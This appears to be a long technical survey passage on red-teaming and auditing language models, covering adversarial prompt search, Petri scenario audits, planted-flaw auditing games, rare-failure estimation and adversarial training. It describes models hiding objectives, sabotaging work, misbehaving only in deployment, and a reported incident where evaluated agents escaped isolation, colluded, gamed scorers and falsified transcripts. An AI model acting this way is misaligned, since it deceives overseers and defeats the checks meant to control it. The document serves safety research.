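Here $\pi_\phi$ is the distribution of prompts that the tester writes. This objective does not reward finding a second kind of failure. If one prompt always gets the highest score, a tester that writes only that prompt is optimal.

Suppose one tester succeeds with 95 prompts out of 100, all using the same trick, and another succeeds with 30 out of 100, using ten different tricks. The second tester gives the developer far more to fix, despite having about a third of the success rate. Developers can add a bonus for prompts unlike the earlier ones, but must then decide how many successes to give up for variety. If the bonus is too large, the tester will write a wide range of prompts that don't make the model fail.

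Hu and colleagues tried to find varied prompts by searching backwards from a harmful response $y$. They sampled prompts from an estimate of $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of prompts that might have come before it, using a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text instead of only continuing it. To measure variety, they represented each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and scored the similarity of pairs, from near 0 for unrelated prompts to near 1 for near-duplicates. The backwards search averaged 0.178, lower than gradient search or a method that makes random changes to a prompt. Its prompts also worked on other models more often than prompts from either method.

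A low similarity score between prompts is only a rough sign of useful variety. Fifty prompts on different topics may all exploit the same weakness, and two similar prompts may make the model fail for different reasons, so testers still have to work out which failures share a cause.

### Agents that play out whole scenarios

Some bad behaviour appears only over a long task, when a model has tools, finds something in a file and has to decide what to do. Anthropic built Petri to automate tests for such behaviour. A person writes a seed instruction describing a situation. In one, a hospital's AI system finds a memo saying that administrators will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments, and it can switch off the monitoring.

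An auditor model then acts out the scenario by writing the target's instructions, playing the user, and inventing the tools and the results they return. If the target refuses to misbehave, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user and self-preservation. The auditor pursues approaches that look promising rather than maximising a single formula, and researchers read the worst-scoring transcripts and revise the seeds.

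Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models in October 2025. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. The tests drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with human misuse.

Some transcripts are hard to interpret. In simulated companies, some models tried to report their employer to outsiders for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the scenario's documents said this was harmless. Anthropic suggests the models were partly responding to the story's structure. Such a transcript shows a real flaw in judgement, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do about actual wrongdoing.

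The auditor also makes mistakes. Early versions gave up after one refusal, or pressed the target so hard that any misbehaviour was weak evidence of the target's own tendencies. In tests of whether a model would alert the authorities unprompted, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know, so the test measured whether the model followed hints. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* adds that the auditor makes up a different environment on every run, which makes repeats of the same scenario hard to compare.

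Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible moves, because some models behave better when they recognise a test. But the more realistic scenarios also hid the opportunity for misconduct later in the conversation and among routine material, and some models never noticed it. A drop in unprompted misconduct can therefore mean that the target did not notice the opportunity, and a tester needs to check for this before attributing the drop to restraint.

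Later work made the tests more like real use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Its measure of how well the transcripts passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. With Petri's third version, Anthropic added a link to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. It also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that outsiders would see the results as neutral.

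### How the judge's errors distort the result

Suppose that a share $f$ of transcripts contain a real failure. The judge catches a share $a$ of these and wrongly flags a share $b$ of the rest. The reported failure rate is then

$$a f + b(1-f)$$

With $f=1\%$, $a=90\%$ and $b=2\%$, the judge flags 2.9% of transcripts, almost three times the true failure rate, and about 69% of those flags are false alarms. The judge classifies about 98% of transcripts correctly, but real failures are so rare that its mistakes on harmless transcripts outnumber them.

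An adversarial search that keeps the prompts the judge scores highest will collect prompts that fool the judge along with prompts that break the model. A false-alarm rate measured on random transcripts may therefore be far too low for the transcripts the search returns. Missed failures do more damage than false alarms, which waste a reader's time, because a search guided by the judge moves away from real failures that score as harmless.

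Anthropic reported several flaws in model judges while developing Petri. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either the lowest score or the highest, and it underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5, also from OpenAI, rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models were closer to theirs. Anthropic described its evidence that judges favor models from their own company as slight.

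Despite explicit instructions not to, judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, apparently because it contained something else worth reporting. Adding categories such as "disappointing behaviour" seemed to make this less common. Judges also invented fewer details when they had to quote the relevant passages before summarising them. Anthropic still advises users to read a sample of transcripts themselves and to compare scores between models instead of giving much weight to absolute scores. Absolute scores depend heavily on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that give the model a chance to show the behaviour.

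### Planting a flaw to see whether the search finds it

When testers find no flaws in a model, their record on models with known flaws is some evidence of how much they would have caught. Christiano had proposed testing the testers this way, and Anthropic did so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025). *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers trained a model to exploit systematic biases in the reward models used in RLHF and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the flaw without being told what it was.

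Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, avoided both problems by giving the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which inspect a network's internal activity. An agent working alone found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to success, and an outside tester who can only send prompts could do neither.

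These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had used the same exercise while developing them. In a separate test, an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel surfaced seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 exercise that mixed three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two benign ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seeds, using the settings of a real pre-release audit. Bowman, who plays the same role in such audits, then had two hours to sort the five models. He classified all five correctly, estimating the chance of sabotage at above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

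The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three. Its transcripts showed clear sabotage by the other two, and the individual transcript scores nearly always reflected this. But the system lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated erratic behaviour. Even within an audit, the average is the wrong statistic for rare, serious failures. Bowman succeeded by reading the worst cases.

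Treutlein and colleagues note that the benign models in the game were more erratic than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out by their scores. But the exercise was easy in another respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to avoid detection and some of them stated their intentions outright.

AuditBench, published in early 2026, contains 56 models trained to conceal planted behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and glowing feedback reserved for Anthropic researchers. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing it. At first many disclosed it when asked, so the researchers collected prompts that led to disclosure and trained the models to answer them without revealing the behaviour.

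Here, adversarial training was used to produce concealment. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the stronger version reduced confessions from about 51% of test prompts to 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% in models trained on conversations, but the planted behaviours remained. Developers who train against a symptom that testers can see may remove it without removing its cause.

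The investigator in AuditBench was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It ran 16 times on each target with each set of tools. In each run it could name ten suspected behaviours, and the run succeeded if any one of them was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, had the target continue them as plain text, and showed the agent the results.

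Tools that examine the target model's internals helped on some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. In one case, such a tool showed the agent features related to AI regulation, which led it to a hidden bias. The agent found that bias in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and in 1 of 16 without it.

The success rate depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger version. On this hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tried the tools only on the easiest group would have greatly overestimated what the tools could find.

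Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. When given the plain text-completion tool, the agent never used it in two thirds of runs. When given summaries of Petri's tests, the agent probed the target about a third as often and pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted flaws. Its success rate fell to 30.9%. The researchers expect more capable agents to use their tools better, so these rates describe one small agent rather than the limit of the method.

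Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training of this kind leaves a compact trace inside a network, whereas a flaw that emerged during ordinary training could be more diffuse. Success at finding some flaws also does not carry over to every kind. Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran a similar exercise with models trained to underperform deliberately on ability tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who could only send prompts and read answers could not identify these models.

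### Keeping the test contained

Christiano's plan for dangerous models depended on simulations in which a terrible act hurts nobody. A basic Petri test meets this requirement almost automatically, because the auditor makes up the result of every command. A target that tries to delete a company's files deletes nothing. More realistic tests lose some of that protection. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside real coding software with real tools, so it puts the target in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. A test of hacking ability has to supply real software to attack, and its safety depends on that isolation.

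In July 2026, models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that it had not released.

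OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, so that they could pass without doing the task as intended. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that an unintended flaw in the benchmark made impossible.

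Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a problem for any method in which a judge reads transcripts and assumes they are accurate.

METR's inquiry had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though METR described those agents as often unreliable. The counts are therefore estimates, but METR and OpenAI agree that agents under evaluation attacked a real company.

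The models were running with reduced safeguards. Testers have good reason to do this, because they want to know what a model can do when its usual protections fail, and Christiano had wanted his departments to work that way. But OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The laboratory test therefore had less protection than ordinary customer use, even though it gave the models harder targets and stronger reasons to look for a way out.

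Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI's plan includes tighter confinement, more monitoring and alerting, checks on the models' written reasoning, and more alignment auditing. The auditing will need the same confinement, because an audit puts a model in situations chosen to make it misbehave.

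## How to estimate the rate of a failure too rare to sample

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to run the model on random inputs from ordinary use and count the failures. If the model fails with probability $\varepsilon$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ trials is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \approx e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

If a system fails at a small rate $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N=1/\varepsilon$ independent trials is about 37%. To rule out a failure rate above $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence, a tester needs about $3/\varepsilon$ trials without a failure.

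*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a company that thinks one crash by its self-driving car would outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and the company would have to drive it at least that far to be reasonably confident that it does. It would take about 30 billion trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that Redwood's filter had the ten nines of reliability Christiano mentioned.

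### What a clean record predicts

Evan Hubinger's essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* has a simple model of how far a tester can trust a clean record. Let $a$ be the unknown probability that the model behaves acceptably on any one trial, and suppose that before testing every value of $a$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of $n$ clean trials is $a^n$, so after seeing them the tester's probability density for $a$ is $(n+1)a^n$. The chance that the next $m$ trials are also clean is

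$$\int_0^1 a^m\,(n+1)\,a^n\,da = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

and the chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

A clean test record is good evidence of reliability only for a deployment much smaller than the test. After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses, about 50% over the next million, and 99.9% over the next billion.

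The uniform prior is pessimistic, since its average failure rate is one half. A tester with good reason to think the failure impossible would get a far lower estimate. But the tests can't establish whether it is impossible, because a million trials would almost certainly all be clean whether the true rate is zero or one in a billion.

The risk is much lower if the developer can survive one failure. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least two failures in 10,000 uses is about 0.01%, a hundredth of the chance of at least one.

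The formula also assumes that test and deployment inputs come independently from the same distribution. The essay warns that this seems to require no detectable difference between the two, and something as simple as the date might reveal which is which. A model that fails only when such a signal indicates deployment could pass any number of tests.

Even a model that can't tell testing from deployment might misbehave at random, hoping to do so first in deployment. Suppose it wants to misbehave at least once in deployment, and misbehaving even once in testing rules that out. If it behaves well on each input with probability $a$, and there are $n$ test inputs and $m$ deployment inputs, its best choice of $a$ satisfies $a^m = n/(n+m)$. When $n = m$, it passes the test half the time, and in half of those cases it misbehaves in deployment. A developer whose model passed the test would again face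 a 50% chance of failure.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a more efficient method than random testing. They used two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a humanoid standing and failed if it fell. The tester could choose only the starting condition $x$ (the shape of the track or the initial pose).

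A fully trained agent fails too rarely to provide much data on its failures. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions of the same agent fell much more often, and the training run had recorded those falls. The researchers used these records to train a failure predictor $f(x)$, a small network that estimates the chance of failure from the starting condition. The network also received a number for how far training had progressed, to account for the agent's improvement.

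The predictor doesn't have to get the overall level right. If it overrates every starting condition by the same factor, it still ranks them correctly.

To search for a failure, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Drawing a fresh batch each time gave some protection in case the predictor was badly wrong about the input it ranked highest. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, over five agents of each kind.

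| Agent | Random testing | Guided search | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The median humanoid search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. Including the time to train the predictor, the humanoid search was 61 times faster and the driving search was 27 times faster.

The researchers also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This was often much better than random testing, but for one humanoid agent none of the old conditions caused a fall. The agent had learned to handle those conditions but still fell from others.

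### Importance sampling

Guided search finds failures quickly but doesn't give their rate, because it picks dangerous inputs on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for the choice. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input in ordinary use and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester picks it. The tester weights each failure by the ratio of the two and averages over all $N$ trials:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

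Here $c_t$ is 1 if trial $t$ fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the tester picks an input a hundred times as often as it normally occurs, a failure on that input counts as a hundredth of a failure.

Suppose that all failures occur on 1% of inputs, and that the model fails on one in 1,000 of these, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who samples only from that 1% will find a failure in about 1,000 trials instead of about 100,000. Weighting each failure by 0.01 then recovers the overall rate, since one failure in 1,000 trials gives an estimate of 0.01/1,000, or one in 100,000.

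In practice the risk varies from input to input, and the tester has to decide how strongly to favour the dangerous ones. Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$$

where $f_*(x)$ is the true chance of failure from $x$. The variance depends on the integral of $p(x)^2 f_*(x)/q(x)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this choice makes it smallest. The square root matters because one starting condition can lead to a crash on one run and not on the next. Take two equally common tracks, one on which the car always crashes and one on which it crashes once in 100 runs. Sampling in proportion to risk would give the second track one run for every 100 on the first, and the few crashes seen there would carry very large weights. The square root makes the ratio 10 to 1.

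The researchers didn't know $f_*$, so they used their predictor $f$ instead. They drew starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, kept each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and ran the agent only on those they kept. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 driving episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These gains, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than the gains in search, because estimating the rate requires covering every kind of failure rather than stopping at the first one found.

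They also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those. Choosing by the weighted estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so choosing the latest version would have been a poor rule.

### When failures lie where the sampler never looks

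The weighted average is unbiased only if the tester has some chance of sampling every input on which the model can fail. In the example above, suppose the model also fails on the other 99% of inputs, at a rate of one in 10,000. The true overall rate is then about one in 9,200, but a tester who samples only the dangerous 1% will still report one in 100,000, which is about eleven times too low. Running more trials will reduce the random error in that estimate but won't correct the bias.

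Sending a few trials to the other inputs doesn't solve the problem. If 100 of 10,000 trials go there, then 99% of the time they produce no failures, and the estimate stays near one in 100,000. Otherwise, they usually produce one failure with a weight of 99, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, roughly 90 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even when the sampler is finding more failures than before. A tester who sees many failures may therefore be overconfident about the rate.

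Uesato and colleagues suggested running random testing alongside the guided method and using the random result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing and catches fairly common failures that the predictor missed. It doesn't help with missed failures that are too rare for random testing to find. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that assigns higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data.

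The method's main assumption is that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. This held well enough in both simulations, but it is a much less safe assumption for failures that appear only after a model becomes more capable.

### Rare outputs of language models

Importance sampling needs the probability of each input in ordinary use, and nobody can calculate that for the prompts people send to a chatbot. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing artificial input distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters or English words. They then estimated how often the model would rank a given token as the most likely to come next.

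The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers. For each model and input distribution, about 4.3 billion random inputs provided the true token frequencies, and the test set was up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use roughly 65,000 model runs, too few for random sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

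Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. The simpler one used gradients to sample tokens that make the failure more likely more often at each position, treating the positions as independent. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, guided by the same kind of gradient search that attackers use to write jailbreaks, so it could find tokens that cause the failure only in combination.

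A third method records the model's activations just before the output on random inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This avoids having to find an input that produces the target, but it is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

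Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by the loss

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over eight input distributions, with the best fixed guess as a baseline.

| Model | Fixed guess | Recombined activations | Independent positions | Random walk |
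|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its errors were still large. The best score on the four-layer model was slightly worse than the loss from overestimating every probability tenfold. That score also benefited from an adjustment Wu and Hilton made to each method's outputs, using a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. They made the adjustment because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero.

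Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those true probabilities, since they are what the method is meant to estimate. They reran the comparison on the same models with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. The importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because they had found no input that produced those tokens. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

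Their own method splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones, since six steps that each have a one in ten chance together have a one in a million chance. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and perturbs them, and repeats this until some produce it. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer recombination for that reason, even though it is less accurate.

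Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search, even though theirs did worse. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but estimating that code's probability is easy if one treats the codes as random. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the inputs found, but training on an estimate from activations might reduce failures that no search can find.

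That is a long way off. A single forbidden token is easy to filter out, as Wu and Hilton note, but the failures people worry about involve long responses or whole plans.

Several methods published in 2026 estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then reweights them to estimate the original model's rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling toward partial responses that look more likely to become harmful. Because the prompt is fixed, these methods don't need a distribution over prompts, but the developer still has to know which prompts to worry about. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*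 (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that a prompt that is nearly always refused may still occasionally get a harmful answer. They call the chance of this the prompt's elicitation probability. A single response shows only whether the prompt succeeded that time, but the elicitation probability shows how likely the prompt is to succeed, even if it never did in the test.

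The overall risk depends mostly on the worst prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, with constants $C$ and $k$ that the researchers fitted to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 reaches $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in prompts has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase, one prompt in 10,000 will reach about 0.2% and one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

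To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each prompt, they measured the probability that each of four Claude models, two of them without safety training, would produce a specific harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest value of this probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

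The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by an average of 2.4. The main method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the average error and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The main method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

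The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response when every prompt gets one answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. A million prompts with a one-in-a-million chance each give a total of 63%, so a deployment can be risky without containing any especially dangerous prompt. Forecasts of this total from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

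Researchers can calculate how likely a model is to write a specific sentence from the model's probabilities, without sampling. But harmful responses can be worded in many ways, so in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and counted those that contained a keyword indicating harm. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time.

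Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts of power-seeking and similar choices, using 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

The experiments covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but checking that would have cost too much. They also drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, so the forecasts account for more prompts but not for different users. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals can send much worse prompts than the fitted curve allows for.

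### The cost of causing a failure

A failure rate means little when an attacker chooses the inputs, so Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the computation an attack takes and plot a "risk-compute curve". After each attempt, they record the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded so far and the average number of arithmetic operations it has used. They summarise the curve by the computation needed to reach 50% success and by an average efficiency, which reflects how much success an attacker gets per unit of computation.

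They applied this to ten models and three attacks, allowing up to ten attempts per request and repeating each test ten times. Increasing a model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters made it 20 times more expensive to reach 50% success with gradient search. The same increase made the stock disguises only 2.8 times more expensive and barely lowered their success rate within ten attempts. Larger size therefore protects a model mainly against gradient search, which few people would use.

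The measure also showed safety declining during training. Tulu 3 is an openly documented family of models, with published versions from each training stage. After the first stage, which trains on example answers, reaching 50% success with the stock disguises took 52 trillion operations. After the last stage, which uses reinforcement learning, it took 26 trillion, and the disguises' success rate within ten attempts had risen from 50% to 90%. A developer who released the final version without repeating the test would have missed the decline.

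Here too, averages hide the categories where a model is weakest. For one model with extra safety training, attacks needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success on harassment as on cybercrime.

Counting only the computation an attack uses leaves out human work. The stock disguises take little computation partly because somebody has already invented them, and the next new one may take a person weeks. The 50% threshold also suits common failures better than catastrophic ones, where a developer would want to know how much computation the first success takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no adaptive attacks, so an attacker who knew a model's defences might need much less computation than their figures suggest.

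## How models are trained on the failures that are found

After testers find prompts that break a language model, the developer has to change the model so that those prompts, and preferably many others like them, stop working. The model might stop failing on those prompts only because it has learned to refuse their particular wordings, or to refuse anything that sounds alarming. What it learns depends mainly on which attacks are in the training data and what the loss function rewards.

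### One round of training

In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) began their training with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with 14 billion parameters, and 100 harmful requests. They attacked the model about 228,000 times, using five methods: gradient search over tokens, an attacker model that rewrites prompts, random scrambling of the text, a genetic algorithm that evolves readable prompts, and a diffusion language model that generates prompts.

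A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and any answer above 0.5 counted as harmful. By this measure, 32,894 attempts succeeded, covering 99 of the 100 requests. The researchers kept at most 16 prompts for each combination of request and attack, so that no single successful attack would dominate the training data. That left 5,784 prompts to train on.

Then comes the update. Write $\tilde x$ for an attacked prompt and $\bar y$ for a refusal that the developer would like to see instead. The simplest loss is

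$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(\bar y_t \mid \tilde x, \bar y_{<t})$$

where $\bar y_t$ is the refusal's token at position $t$ and $\bar y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is small when the model finds each token of the refusal likely, so lowering it makes the refusal more probable.

Every example in this training set ends in a refusal, so a model trained on nothing else tends to refuse everything. Developers therefore add a penalty on drift. They take harmless prompts $b$ and compare the model with $\theta_0$, a frozen copy from before the training:

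$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_b\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid b)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid b)\big)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. A larger $\lambda$ preserves ordinary behaviour more strongly but usually reduces robustness. After the update, the developer attacks the new model and repeats the process.

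### Why the attacks have to be fresh

Akhondzadeh and colleagues rebuilt their pool of attacks before every round, and its make-up changed quickly.

| Rounds completed | Successful attempts | Requests broken, of 100 | Successes from gradient search | Successes from diffusion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,894 | 99 | 13,282 | 10,820 |
| 1 | 2,986 | 98 | 170 | 2,290 |
| 2 | 230 | 47 | 15 | 201 |
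| 3 | 66 | 20 | 36 | 29 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

After one round the number of successful attempts had fallen by 91%, but some attack still worked on 98 of the 100 requests. Gradient search had supplied 40% of the original successes and now supplied 6%, while diffusion prompts supplied most of the rest. A developer who kept training on the first pool would have spent much of the effort on failures that had already gone. (The researchers ran no comparison with a fixed pool, so they can't say how much of their final result comes from refreshing it.)

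Memorising the 100 training requests doesn't seem to be the main reason the pool shrank on Qwen. After three rounds, attacks broke the model on 20 of those requests and on 22 of 100 requests that the researchers had kept for testing. The gap was wider on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model from Meta. After five rounds, attacks still broke it on 9 training requests and 23 test requests, although the test also repeated each plain request more often.

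Generating new attacks takes a lot of compute because text is discrete. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about a million single-token changes, and a standard gradient search tests a batch of them at each of 250 steps. Training repeats this search for every request in every round.

Early work on adversarial training ran a compute-intensive discrete search to produce its adversarial examples. Hu and colleagues cite HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, as an example.

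### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model's first operation is to turn each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Unlike tokens, embeddings can move by small amounts. In 2024 Xhonneux and colleagues used this to make the inner search far cheaper. Their adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ directly to the embeddings, so one gradient calculation shows how to shift every number at once. Hu and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude more efficient than discrete search and use this version of its loss:

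$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(\bar y \mid x+\delta)$$

Here $x$ is the embedded prompt, $y$ is a harmful answer and $\bar y$ is a refusal. The adversary chooses $\delta$ to maximize this difference, which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The developer then changes $\theta$ to reduce it, which makes $y$ less likely and $\bar y$ more likely. The developer's training objective also includes a retention penalty like the one above.

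A perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any word, so users can't type it as an attack, but training on perturbed embeddings still helps against attacks they can type. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, this training cut the success rate of gradient search from 39% of requests to 4%, and that of random scrambling from 99% to 0%. Prompts written by a diffusion model still succeeded on 88% of requests, down from 98%.

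Hu and colleagues explain this by separating two sources of error. The first is failing to find the worst perturbation around a given training prompt, which continuous training handles well. The second is that the training prompts cover only a small part of what people might write. Twenty gradient steps from an English request in the present tense may never get near the same request in another language or in the past tense.

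### Sampling a wider range of prompts

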